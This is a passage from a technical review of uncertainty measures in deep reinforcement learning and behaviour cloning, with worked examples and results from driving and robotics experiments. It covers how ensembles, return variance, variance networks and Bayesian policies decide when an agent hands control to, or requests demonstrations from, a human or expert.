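Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, give a simulated car ten networks with random priors. For each action, the car divides the standard deviation of the ten Q-values by their mean. It discards every action for which this ratio is above 0.2 and takes the best of those left. If none is left, it brakes and gives way. Another system might ask a person at that point.

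The threshold was based on the trained agent's behavior in ordinary traffic, where the ratio for the chosen action averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases. The ratio for the other actions was often higher, as expected, because a trained agent seldom takes actions it rates as poor and so has little data on them. Averaging the ratio over all actions could therefore trigger requests because of actions the agent would not have taken.

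Dividing by the mean makes the threshold independent of the reward scale, but the ratio becomes very large in magnitude when the mean is near zero. The ratio is negative when the mean is negative, so the rule, taken literally, would accept any action with a negative mean, however much the networks disagree. The filter could also reject a promising but uncertain action and keep one that all ten networks predict will end in a crash.

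The table compares three ways to measure disagreement, using three networks and two actions. The chosen action is the one with the higher mean.

| Estimates for action 1 | Estimates for action 2 | RCMP score | Variance for the chosen action | Best action in each network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 5, 9 | 5.67 | 0.67 or 10.67 (tie) | 1, tie, 2 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 2, 12, 22 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 2, 2, 2 |
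| 20, 20, 20 | −100, −60, −20 | 533.3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5, 5, 5 | −4, 4, 12 | 21.3 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 |

Using the variance for the chosen action avoids a needless request in the third row, where the networks disagree only about how bad the other action is. It still gives a false alarm in the second row. In the fourth row this variance is zero, even though one network gives the other action a much higher value and a person might know that this network is right.

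Comparing the best action in each network removes the false alarm, but if two actions are almost equally good, tiny errors will make the networks rank them differently, and the agent will ask for help when the choice hardly matters. The variance of the *difference* between the two Q-values handles both cases. It is 6 in the first row, 0 in the second, and close to 0 for two nearly equal actions on which the networks differ only slightly. In the third row it is again very high, so it too can prompt a needless request.

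Ignoring the overall level can also hide cases where a person could help. In the second row, 0 might mean a likely crash and 20 a safe landing. A person who kept control for several steps might then prevent a crash, even though all three networks agree on the next action. Networks that agree on an action can also all be wrong about it.

### Why Q-learning makes this harder

A DQN's training target includes the network's own value estimate for the next state, whereas ordinary supervised learning uses fixed answers supplied from outside the model. The uncertainty estimate for a state therefore has to include uncertainty about the states that follow it.

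Suppose a step leads from state s₁ to state s₂ without any reward, and there is no discounting. Three networks estimate the value of s₂ as 40, 60 and 80. If each trains on its own target, they learn the same three values for s₁, and the variance of 266.7 carries over. If they all train on the average target of 60, they all learn 60 for s₁, and the variance there is zero, even though the value of s₁ is no more certain than that of s₂. Each head of a bootstrapped DQN has its own target network to prevent this loss of variance.

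Methods that sample weights can lose the uncertainty in the same way. Suppose a network's estimate for s₁ has mean *m* and variance σ², and the target from s₂ is an independent random draw with mean m′ and variance σ′². The expected squared error is

(m − m′)² + σ² + σ′²

Training can reduce this squared error by setting m = m′ and σ = 0, however large σ′ is. Osband and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that most variational methods for reinforcement learning used it. With Bayesian layers, the prior penalty keeps some variance at s₁, but that variance does not come from s₂.

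Separate targets also have a drawback, because each network trains on its own errors. A network that overrates s₂ by 20 learns to overrate s₁ and every state that leads to it. This is useful if the error comes from missing data, but accidental errors spread in the same way, so networks may disagree about states the agent has visited many times.

Some errors are common to all the networks and do not show up in the variance between them. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and a network's estimate of each is independently off by +10 or −10 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates averages 5, so the maximum in the target is too high on average for every member of the ensemble.

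Training the networks on the same data has a similar effect. If the only three steeply tilted landings in the replay buffer happened to succeed, every network learns that steep tilts are safe. Resampling the buffer does not help, because no resample can contain a steeply tilted landing that failed.

Finally, the targets change during training as the agent's play improves, so the members' estimates can diverge even as data accumulate. Results differ on whether the variance falls. It fell in Da Silva and colleagues' grid world. In CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, Charpentier and colleagues found that only the evidential network's uncertainty decreased during training. For dropout, the ensemble and deep kernel learning, uncertainty rose or did not settle. The scale of the Q-values may explain part of the difference. The CartPole agent earns one point per step, so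 its Q-values grow as it improves, up to about 87 with their discount factor and step limit. If the estimates keep differing by the same percentage, their variance grows too. In the grid world, the true Q-values always lie between −1 and 1.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work tries to get the benefits of a large ensemble from one model. Zanger and colleagues do this with a made-up learning problem whose solution they know in advance:

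1. They fix a random network *g*, which plays the part of a Q-function.
2. For each recorded step, they compute the artificial reward g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take next. Under these rewards, *g* is the correct Q-function by construction.
3. They train a second network *u* on the artificial rewards in the usual way.
4. They use the squared difference between *u* and *g* as the uncertainty.

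If the data cover everything the policy will do later, *u* can recover *g* and the difference between them vanishes. If the policy will later take an action missing from the data, an error remains, and training carries it back to earlier states. The difference can therefore be large in a familiar state that leads to unfamiliar ones, so it can give a person the early warning they need. For infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble.

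One test of the new method used agents that had to reach a door of a given colour in a grid. The training data came from a policy that failed systematically in some layouts. The agent could reject some tasks before attempting them, based on the uncertainty of its preferred first action. On the largest grid, the average return was 3.4 with random rejection, 4.6 with an ensemble of three networks, 6.1 with 15, 6.5 with 35 and 6.7 with the new method. The last two results are too close to separate. Rejecting tasks by how unfamiliar the starting state was, without accounting for later steps, gave 2.3, which is worse than random rejection. The gain from 3 networks to 15 suggests that very small ensembles perform considerably worse than larger ones. However, handing over a whole task at the start is easier than choosing when to hand over in the middle of a run.

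*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) also estimates ensemble variance with one model. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeks a substitute that needs fewer resources than a full set of separate networks.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found two faults in random priors, the first being that disagreement can collapse in the gaps between clusters of data. The usual random networks are nearly linear over the whole range, so a trainable part that cancels the prior at the data points tends to cancel it between those points too. They replace these networks with sums of random cosine waves. A length setting determines how quickly the prior varies, and therefore how far from the data the ensemble members start to disagree.

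The second fault arises from the targets. Training the sum of *f* and *p* is equivalent to training *f* alone on the altered reward

r + γp(s′, a′) − p(s, a)

If the prior is 3 in the current state and −2 in the next, it adds about −5 to the reward. The fuel penalty for an ordinary step in Lunar Lander with the main engine on is only 0.3, so the prior could outweigh such a reward. The proposed remedy is to split the network into parts. One learns the Q-value from the real rewards alone, another learns to cancel the prior where there are data, and a third carries what remains of the prior back from later states. In a pole-swinging task, the resulting uncertainty tracked the actual errors in the values more closely than it did with ordinary training. The paper gives no guarantee of calibration, and its experiments cover only tasks with compact numerical states, not camera images.

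*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) criticises dropout and Bayesian layers for failing to maintain uncertainty over long sequences of steps. It places the prior on the process that generates the data rather than on the network's weights, and draws whole Q-functions from the result. This is similar to the bootstrap. Osband and colleagues noted in 2016 that giving each recorded step a random, exponentially distributed weight closely resembles a Dirichlet process posterior.

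All these methods estimate the *average* return, and the networks' estimates can be similar even when the outcome of each run is highly uncertain. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) therefore uses an ensemble in which each member predicts the whole distribution of returns. Disagreement between the predicted distributions measures epistemic uncertainty, and the variance of the average distribution measures aleatoric uncertainty.

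## The variance of the return

The return variance measures how widely the results of individual runs from the same state spread when the agent acts alone.

Suppose a lander in a certain state scores +100 or −100 with equal probability. The average return is 0 and every run ends 100 points away from it, so the return variance is 100² = 10,000. After enough training, all the networks in an ensemble estimate a Q-value near 0, so their estimates differ little. In a second state, the lander always crashes and scores −100. The networks' estimates again differ little, but the return variance is zero. An agent that requests help when the return variance is high will therefore request it in the first state but not in the second, where it is certain to crash.

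### A recursion for the second moment

The direct way to measure return variance is to run the agent many times from the same state, which takes a simulator and a lot of runs. A cheaper way uses the steps the agent takes in training anyway. It starts from the identity

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])²

The average return E[R] is the Q-value, which the agent already learns. The missing part is the average squared return, or second moment, written M(s, a). If R′ is the return from the next state onwards, then R = r + γR′, and squaring both sides gives

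R² = r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′²

Over many runs that continue from the next state s′ with action a′, R′ averages Q(s′, a′) and R′² averages M(s′, a′). The training target for M is therefore

r² + 2γr Q(s′, a′) + γ²M(s′, a′)

and the return variance is M(s, a) − Q(s, a)². Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, credit the first such recursion to a 1982 paper by Sobel.

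For example, suppose there is no discounting and a step with a reward of −1 leads to a state whose return is always 50. The target for M is 1 − 100 + 2,500 = 2,401. The Q-value is 49, whose square is also 2,401, so the variance is zero, as it should be for a return that never varies.

Singi and colleagues' printed equation omits the factor *r* from the middle term. In this example it would give 1 + 100 + 2,500 = 2,601, and a variance of 200 for an outcome that is certain. The mistake may be only in the printed text, because most of their learned variances resemble those they measured by simulation, but anyone implementing the method needs to include the factor.

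Tamar and colleagues use a maze to show what the variance adds to the average return. A ball bounces between obstacles with a slightly random velocity, and each step subtracts 1 point. The average return was roughly proportional to the distance from the target, but the variance was not. It was higher in one area before the first turn than at the point farthest from the target. Mapping this took 3,000 runs with the recursion and 1,250,000 with direct sampling.

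### Small errors in Q become large errors in variance

The method subtracts the square of the Q-value from M, and the agent learns these two large numbers separately. If the return is certain to be 100, M is 10,000 and the variance should be zero. But if the Q-value is 1% too high, at 101, the estimated variance is −201, and if it is 1% too low, the estimate is +199. The agent might then fail to make a request when it should, or make a needless one.

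Negative values do occur in practice. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, let the average return learn ten times faster than the second moment, and the estimated variance dropped well below zero before it recovered. They propose learning the variance directly, with the target

δ² + γ²v(s′), where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

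Here V(s) is the average return from state *s*, and δ is the surprise in a single step, the gap between the return the agent expected and the return it now expects. The return variance, *v*, is the discounted sum of squared surprises. This version did at least as well as the second-moment method in the paper's tests and was less sensitive to the learning rates.

Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, keeps the second moment but clips the variance to the range the rewards allow. Peng also proves an upper bound on the number of steps needed for a given accuracy. The bound's main term grows with the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ), compared with the third power for the average return. The proof covers a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, so it doesn't apply to a DQN.

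### HULA

Singi and colleagues built their request method, HULA (Human-in-the-loop Uncertainty-aware Learning Agent), on the second moment. Training needs no expert:

1. The agent collects runs with its current policy.
2. The program updates the Q-values in the usual way.
3. It updates M with the target above, taking a′ to be the action with the highest Q-value in the next state.
4. It repeats these steps until the Q-values settle.

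Q and M are tables for small problems, while larger ones use a second neural network for M alongside the DQN. Ending training once Q converges saves time, but M may still be inaccurate because its target depends on Q.

In use, the agent computes M − Q² at every step and requests an action from the expert if the result is at or above a threshold. The paper's introduction states the opposite, that the agent asks when the variance falls *below* the threshold, but the algorithm asks at high variance.

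Two of the three test environments were slippery gridworlds, in which the agent knew its exact position and had to reach a goal. Walking into a trap ended the episode, and each step carried a small penalty. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise, so even a perfect policy could end in a trap. The third environment was the map with identical-looking places described earlier, where the agent saw only the 5-by-5 patch of cells around it.

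The expert in the slippery worlds always knew the best move, and its moves never slipped, whereas a real robot crossing ice would still slip with a person steering it. This makes return variance look better than it might elsewhere, because the expert removes the randomness that the variance measures.

Singi and colleagues checked HULA's variance estimates by simulating many runs of the same policy without help and comparing which states had the highest variance. Four of HULA's top five states were also in the simulated top five in both the "trap world", where the agent has to walk around traps, and the world seen through a window, but only one of five matched in the "shortcut world". For the top ten, eight states matched in the trap world, seven in the world seen through a window and six in the shortcut world. The comparison covers few states, and a mismatch matters little if several states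 have almost the same variance. The matches show that HULA estimates the variance fairly well, but they don't show that help is most valuable in those states.

### The agent that paid to ask

The comparison agent could call the expert as one of its actions, with a penalty for each call during training. Agents trained with a higher penalty asked less often. Singi and colleagues excluded the penalty when scoring the agents, so the returns were comparable. Training each of these agents in the slippery worlds took about 70,000 expert calls, which is feasible when the expert is a program but hardly when it is a person.

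In the trap world, HULA and the penalty-based agent achieved similar returns for the same number of calls. In the window world, HULA did better when the agents had between about three and eight calls, and the two were similar with more calls. In the shortcut world, the penalty-based agent did better.

The penalty-based agent won because it could include the expert's help in its plans. Suppose a safe detour is worth 60 points. A narrow alley between traps is worth 90 or −100 with equal probability if the agent is alone, which averages −5, and a certain 90 with the expert's help. HULA learns its Q-values without the expert, so it takes the detour. The return there has zero variance, so HULA never asks for help and scores 60. The penalty-based agent has experienced the expert's help in the alley. Even if training deducts 20 points for the calls, the alley is worth 70, so the agent goes there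 and asks for help.

HULA's threshold can therefore improve the route that the agent would take alone, but it cannot make the agent choose a route that is good only with help. Its advantage is that changing the threshold lets one trained agent work with many advice budgets, whereas the penalty-based method needs a new agent for each budget. In the shortcut world, no penalty that Singi and colleagues tried produced an agent that could finish the task with two calls.

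### Variance networks

A variance network has two outputs for each action, a mean μ and a variance σ². Nuttall proposed it as a signal for requesting advice, where earlier work had relied on ensembles and dropout. The network trains on the ordinary DQN target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the loss

L = average of [ (y − μ)² + κ( (y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ² ) ]

The part in the inner brackets trains the network to estimate its own noise level. Suppose the squared error in some state averages 4. With σ² = 1, that part is 4 + 0 = 4. With σ² = 4 it falls to 1 + 1.39 = 2.39, and with σ² = 16 it rises again to 0.25 + 2.77 = 3.02. It is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error. Dividing by σ² also gives noisy states less weight in training, so the loss includes the plain squared error to keep the mean learning in those states. The constant κ sets the balance between the two parts, and Nuttall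 tried values from 0.001 to 1.

The network learns the variance of the *target*, which is usually much smaller than the variance of the return. Suppose the lander will score +100 or −100 depending on a gust three steps from now. One step from now, both outcomes are still equally likely, so the target is 0 every time and the network learns a variance of about zero. The target varies between +100 and −100 only at the step where the gust hits. An appendix to *RUDDER* (2018) points out that, in general, the target's variance excludes the variance of later rewards when the target contains a fixed estimate of the next Q-value. In the recursion of Sherstan and colleagues, a variance network learns only the δ² term.

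This affects when the agent asks for help. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return variance is already about 6,700 at twenty steps before the gust, so an agent with a threshold of 5,000 would ask on each of those steps, even if the person can't do anything useful yet. A variance network marks the step where chance decides the outcome, which may be too late for the person to help.

The size of the learned variance can also be wrong. Because σ² tracks the squared error, a network that keeps predicting the wrong mean includes that error in its estimate of the noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) notes that such variances may be too high or poorly calibrated. Its method trains several variance networks and combines their variances with the spread of their means.

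### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional Q-learning predicts the full distribution of returns for each action, for example as a list of quantiles, instead of only the average. The return variance can be calculated directly from this distribution, but it doesn't capture the distribution's shape. For example, a return with a 10% chance of −100 and a 90% chance of 0 has a variance of 900, and so does a return with a 10% chance of +100 and a 90% chance of 0, but only the first risks a large loss.

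Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, tested a variance threshold on a simulated truck crossing a busy intersection with a blocked view. When the variance exceeded the threshold, a backup policy stopped the truck before the intersection if it still could. Without a threshold, the truck collided in 1.7% of runs and took 33 seconds on average. A moderate threshold cut collisions to 0.2% but raised the average time to 39 seconds, and a strict one eliminated collisions but raised it to 61 seconds. The truck responded to high variance by waiting for a clearer view, which is possible at an intersection but not in free fall.

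Learned distributions can show risk that isn't there. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) looked for states where a network predicted different risks for its two best actions, then simulated 2,000 runs for each action. Across three algorithms and three small video games, the simulations refuted 40–95% of the strongest predictions. For one algorithm in Breakout, a fifth of these predictions came from states where the ball was already lost. All 2,000 runs ended with the same return, but the network still predicted a wide range.

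The networks did much better in a simple corridor where the agent could see the size of each coin-flip gamble, and simulations there confirmed 96–100% of the real gambles. Prasad tested differences in risk between actions, not the total variance that a request rule would use, so the refutation rates do not apply directly to such a rule. The lost-ball states are still a warning that a network may not predict zero variance when failure is certain.

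### When high variance is a good reason to ask

The table splits each of the two cases from the start of this section according to whether a person could improve the outcome.

| Situation | Q-value | Return variance | Does the agent ask? | Would a person help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 or −100, decided by a gust nobody can foresee | 0 | 10,000 | Yes | No |
| +100 or −100, decided by something the person can see | 0 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
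| Certain −100, and nothing can prevent it | −100 | 0 | No | No |
| Certain −100, but a better pilot would land | −100 | 0 | No | Yes |

The agent is right to ask for help at high variance when the person has something it lacks, such as the full map in the window world. If the person can turn the even gamble into a certain +100, asking gains the agent 100 points on average.

The agent should ask for help even at zero variance if it has a consistent flaw, such as braking too late, that the person does not share. A pilot who turns a certain −100 into +100 gains 200 points, twice as much as in the gamble, but the variance never triggers a request. A second threshold on the Q-value would catch this case, since a Q-value of −100 is a warning in itself. It would also trigger requests when the crash is unavoidable, but those would take up only some of the person's attention.

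### Unfamiliar states

Return variance describes the randomness in the runs the agent has experienced. In a state unlike any of them, both M and Q are guesses. If the networks output 9,000 for M and 95 for Q, the estimated variance is −25, and the agent does not defer to the human. A variance network or a distributional network has the same problem, because nothing in its training forces the predicted spread to grow in states far from the data.

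In the truck experiments, Hoel and colleagues therefore added an ensemble with random priors to detect unfamiliar traffic. They trained an ensemble agent with cars driving at up to 15 metres per second and tested it with cars driving at up to 25. Collisions rose sharply as the cars got faster. A strict threshold on network disagreement reduced collisions almost to zero, but more runs timed out.

They also combined the two signals, letting the truck act on its own choice only if both the return variance and the disagreement were low. This helped even in ordinary traffic. With a threshold on return variance alone, the combined network had collisions in 0.3% of runs and took 47 seconds. Tightening that threshold until the collisions stopped raised the time to 71 seconds. Adding a threshold on disagreement instead also stopped the collisions, but raised the time to only 49 seconds. The second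 threshold probably helped because some dangerous situations were rare in training, so the networks still disagreed about them.

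## Bayesian behaviour cloning: uncertainty about what the expert would do

A behaviour-cloned policy trains without rewards, so it has no Q-values or other estimates of the return. It can, however, be uncertain about which action the expert would take in the current state. This uncertainty is a natural basis for asking the expert for help, because the expert's answer provides the information the policy lacks.

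### From weights to actions

A Bayesian policy combines the predictions of many possible networks:

p(a | s, D) = ∫ p(a | s, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the set of recorded demonstrations, θ is a complete set of weights, and p(θ | D) is the posterior. The integral averages the action probabilities over all possible weights, with likelier weights counting for more. In practice, the program draws M sets of weights from an approximate posterior and averages their outputs:

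p(a | s, D) ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ p(a | s, θᵢ)

As with Q-networks, the samples can come from Bayesian layers, Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. They can also come from a Laplace approximation, which is more practical for very large policies.

Training a cloned policy is simpler than training a Bayesian DQN because the expert's recorded actions are fixed targets. For the same reason, the policy's uncertainty covers only the current step. It may be low for an action that leads straight into an unfamiliar state, whereas a Q-network's uncertainty can also reflect unfamiliar states further ahead.

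For a continuous action such as a steering angle, each sampled network outputs a mean μᵢ and, in some designs, a noise variance vᵢ. The total variance is

Var(a | s) = (1/M) Σᵢ vᵢ + (1/M) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. Suppose three sampled networks steer 2, 4 and 6 degrees, each with a noise variance of 1. The total is 1 + 2.67 = 3.67. The 1 is aleatoric, since it reflects how much the expert's own steering varies in this state, and the 2.67 is epistemic. *Active Improvement of Control Policies with Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model* (2020) makes the same split for a different type of policy, and its robot seeks new demonstrations only where the epistemic part is large.

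### Did the expert do both, or does the policy not know?

For a choice among a few actions, entropy replaces variance. The entropy of a list of probabilities is H = −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one action has all the probability and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for an even choice between two. The total entropy splits into two parts:

H(average of the samples) = average of the samples' entropies + mutual information

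The table applies this to two actions and two weight samples.

| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The averaged policy is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so the total entropy is the same throughout. In the first row, both networks have learned that the expert took both actions about equally often. In the second row, each network puts almost all its probability on a different action, and this disagreement reflects uncertainty about what the expert would do.

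Mutual information also measures how much one answer from the expert would reveal about the weights on average. If the expert picks the first action in the second row, that answer rules out the second network. In the first row, either answer fits both networks equally well, so asking the expert gives no information about the weights.

Du and colleagues use the variance of the outputs, summed over the actions, as their signal. If the outputs are probabilities, this signal behaves much like mutual information. It is 0 in the first row, 0.5 in the second and 0.18 in the third.

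### Tests on cloned drivers

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, compared these measures on networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. One network output a steering angle, and the other chose among 200 quarter-degree intervals. They ran each image through the network 128 times with dropout, and for 200 images they judged by eye whether the predicted angle would keep the car on the road. Mutual information identified the unsafe angles with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the variance of the angle. The two networks made different errors, so the gap may not be due to the measures alone.

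Mutual information also rose before crashes. With a threshold chosen for three seconds' warning, it detected 73% of crashes with a false alarm rate of 28%. The simulator sent about six images a second, so if the 28% rate held for every image, a person would get more than one false alarm per second of safe driving. Mutual information ignores how far apart the steering options are. Two sampled networks that differ by a quarter of a degree can produce the same mutual information as two that steer in opposite directions.

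In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used the same simulator for a larger test with 265 failures. Some came from weather and lighting the networks had not been trained on, and others from deliberately flawed networks driving in sunshine. The researchers set each threshold from the uncertainty in normal driving. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that preceded a failure, averaged over warning times of one to three seconds.

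| Method | Precision | Failures caught 1 s ahead | Failures caught 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 98% | 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 100% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 100% | 84% |

Dropout caught almost as many failures as the ensembles but raised far more false alarms. On a combined score that gives extra weight to missed failures, the ensembles reached 90–94 out of 100 and dropout 73–76. Running more dropout passes did not help. An ensemble of five networks was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6 for 32 dropout passes.

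These results are encouraging for ensembles, but precision would be lower on a road where failures are rarer. Grewal and colleagues also computed the uncertainties by running newly trained networks on recordings of other networks' driving. The test therefore shows that the view from the car looked unfamiliar before a failure, which is not quite the same as the driving network's uncertainty about its next action.

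### Learning the threshold

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, let a search procedure choose the threshold. Their policy uses dropout with learned dropout rates, plus an output for the noise variance, and its signal combines both kinds of uncertainty. The expert is a controller that repeatedly plans the best sequence of movements, 40 to 60 times a second. The search works as follows:

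1. The program draws candidate thresholds from a Gaussian distribution.
2. For each candidate, the network controls the system until something unusual happens, and continues until its uncertainty exceeds the candidate. The expert then takes over for the rest of the run.
3. The run earns 1 point for each step under the network's control, plus a bonus equal to the maximum number of steps if the task succeeds.
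4. The program fits a new Gaussian to the best candidates and repeats the process.

Without the points for the network's own steps, the search would return a threshold of zero, because the expert is better at the task.

In one test, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it while the cart's mass suddenly fell from 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. In another, a simulated one-fifth-scale car drove at 5 metres per second towards a type of obstacle that was missing from the network's training images. The network returned control in time for the expert to avoid the obstacle.

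Lee and colleagues suggest that a human could take the expert's place, but they tested only the controller in that role. The points reward the latest handover from which the controller can still recover. A person reacts more slowly, so the same threshold could leave them too little time. In the driving simulator, the uncertainty rose far later than the researchers wanted.

### Fifty steps in a row

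Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence*, give control to a person only after the signal has stayed high for a while. A Bayesian network learned to steer a simulated racing car by copying a conventional controller on a single track. Its signal is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the sampled steering values as a percentage of their mean:

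CV = 100 σ/μ

Manual control begins when CV has been outside the range from −3 to 3 for 50 consecutive steps, and ends when it has been inside the range for 50. This prevents a single noisy reading from causing a handover, but it delays each switch by a tenth of a second, since a step lasts 2 milliseconds.

Dividing by the mean causes trouble on straight roads, where the mean is near zero, as with the ratio that Hoel and colleagues used. If σ is 0.01, CV is 2 in a bend where the mean steering value is 0.5, but 100 on a nearly straight stretch where the mean is 0.01. The rule could therefore trigger a handover where the car only needs to continue straight ahead, and allow more disagreement in a sharp bend.

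In the experiments, the network drove a 7-kilometre lap of a new track without help. On more twisted tracks, the rule required manual steering at some hairpin bends. Kumari and colleagues do not report how often the car would have crashed there without help, so the experiments show that the handover mechanism works but not that it acted at the right moments.

### Asking for demonstrations

The agent in *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues, 2019) stops and requests new demonstrations, whereas the systems above hand over control. It must handle changes that it cannot observe directly, such as a heavier limb, so its input is a short history of states, actions and rewards, from which the network can infer how the body responds.

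The agent averages the standard deviation of its sampled actions over the last few steps and compares the result with *c*Ω, where Ω is the average uncertainty over the conditions it has already trained on and *c* is a constant. If the result is higher, the agent gets demonstrations for the current conditions, retrains and starts again. In simulation, it earned nearly as much reward as an agent that asked for demonstrations under all conditions, but with fewer requests. Lowering *c* or shortening the averaging period led to more requests with little extra reward.

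Thakur and colleagues also compared the Bayesian network with a Gaussian process, which predicts an action from the similarity between the current input and the recorded inputs. A Gaussian process computes its uncertainty exactly, without sampling network weights, but needs more computation. On a simple task in which a sliding mass had to stop at a given point, the Gaussian process did well with 6 inputs and much worse with 18, while the network's performance hardly changed. The Gaussian process failed altogether on simulated running and swimming robots. It may still be worth trying for a task like Lunar Lander, which has only eight inputs.

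To check whether the uncertainty predicts success, the researchers trained the network to swing up a real pendulum with one weight attached, then tested it with other weights. Runs with higher total uncertainty earned less total reward. But both totals cover the whole run, and a failed swing can bring the pendulum into unfamiliar positions, so part of the relationship may come from uncertainty that rose after the failure began.

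*Introspective Visuomotor Control* (2021) describes a robot arm that tries to reduce its uncertainty by moving instead of asking a human for help. It uses dropout to detect a likely failure, predicts how uncertain the policy would be after different movements, and moves to where the predicted uncertainty is lowest.

### When the expert supplies the yardstick

The training scheme of Ross and colleagues, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states it reaches, is known as DAgger. Letting an unfinished policy act can be dangerous, so later versions add a rule for when the expert takes over. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, use the following rule at each step:

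1. The expert proposes an action.
2. The learner's network proposes N actions, each with different units switched off by dropout.
3. The program computes the share of these actions that lie within a distance τ of the expert's.
4. If the share is at least *p*, the learner's average action goes ahead. Otherwise the expert's does.

In the main experiment, τ was 0.3 and *p* was 0.6. If five of ten proposals lie within 0.3 of the expert's action, the share is 0.5, which is below *p*, so the expert acts. The rule responds to scattered proposals. It also detects when all ten proposals agree on the wrong action, because the share is then zero, whereas a signal computed from the learner's outputs alone cannot detect this error.

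DropoutDAgger requires the expert to choose an action at every step, whether or not the learner needs help. That is acceptable when the expert is a program, as it was in the experiments, but it saves a human expert no effort. The method is therefore a way to train safely, but it doesn't provide a rule for when to request help.

On a simulated running robot, the learner and expert together earned about as much reward during training as the expert alone, while the other versions of DAgger lost reward. One of those versions compared a single proposal with the expert's action, so using the spread of the proposals probably helped, although that version also used a looser tolerance (0.6 instead of 0.3).

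Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the human driver decide when to take over during training, and use the interventions to find a threshold. The learner is an ensemble that outputs steering and speed. Its "doubt" is the length of the list of variances, one per output:

doubt = √(variance of steering² + variance of speed²)

With variances of 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt is 0.05. The program records the doubt each time the driver takes over. It sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these records, because later records come from a policy closer to the final one.

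The researchers then started the finished policy from simulated states on either side of the threshold.

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

*HG-DAgger* therefore gives good evidence that doubt separates safer starting states from more dangerous ones. The test may have been fairly easy, though. Starting positions ranged up to 6 metres from the middle of a road with two 3-metre lanes, so the car may sometimes have started off the road.

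Kelly and colleagues did not use doubt to trigger handovers during a run. Because the threshold is an average, the driver must have taken over at lower doubt in some cases, perhaps about half. In those cases, a system that waited for doubt to reach the threshold would have handed over control later than the driver took it, or not at all.

### Experts who disagree

A policy can be highly uncertain without needing help. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) gives the example of two teachers who prefer different actions in the same state, both optimal. An agent that has learned from both assigns probability to each action, so a rule based on total uncertainty makes it ask repeatedly, even though the answers cannot remove the uncertainty while the teachers continue to disagree.

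Mutual information solves this problem if every sampled network can represent both choices, as in the first row of the entropy table. But each network may learn to copy only one teacher. The samples are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the mutual information is 0.69 even though both actions are good and well represented in the data. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) describes this problem in ensembles of flexible robot policies, where each member may predict a different valid plan with high confidence. If the policies output whole sequences of actions, the plans can also diverge over time, which makes the variance grow rapidly.

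Whether such a request is needless depends on what the agent would do without help. An agent that follows one ensemble member's plan may do fine. The surgical robot in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) carries out the average of its ensemble's action sequences and uses their covariance to detect unfamiliar scenes. The average of two good plans can be a bad one, so a robot that averages plans has a reason to stop when the members disagree, even in a familiar scene.

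Ignoring aleatoric uncertainty can be just as risky. If half the recorded drivers steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 10 degrees right, a network that outputs a single angle and trains on the squared error learns to steer at 0 degrees, straight into the obstacle. With enough recordings, all the sampled networks predict this angle, so the epistemic variance is close to zero. A separate noise output would show a variance of 100 square degrees, but a rule based only on epistemic uncertainty would ignore it.

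*Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* trains the agent to ask for help when it predicts too little progress towards the goal, which avoids having to decide whose action is right. In two navigation tasks, the agent made far fewer requests without performing worse.

### Gaps between demonstrations

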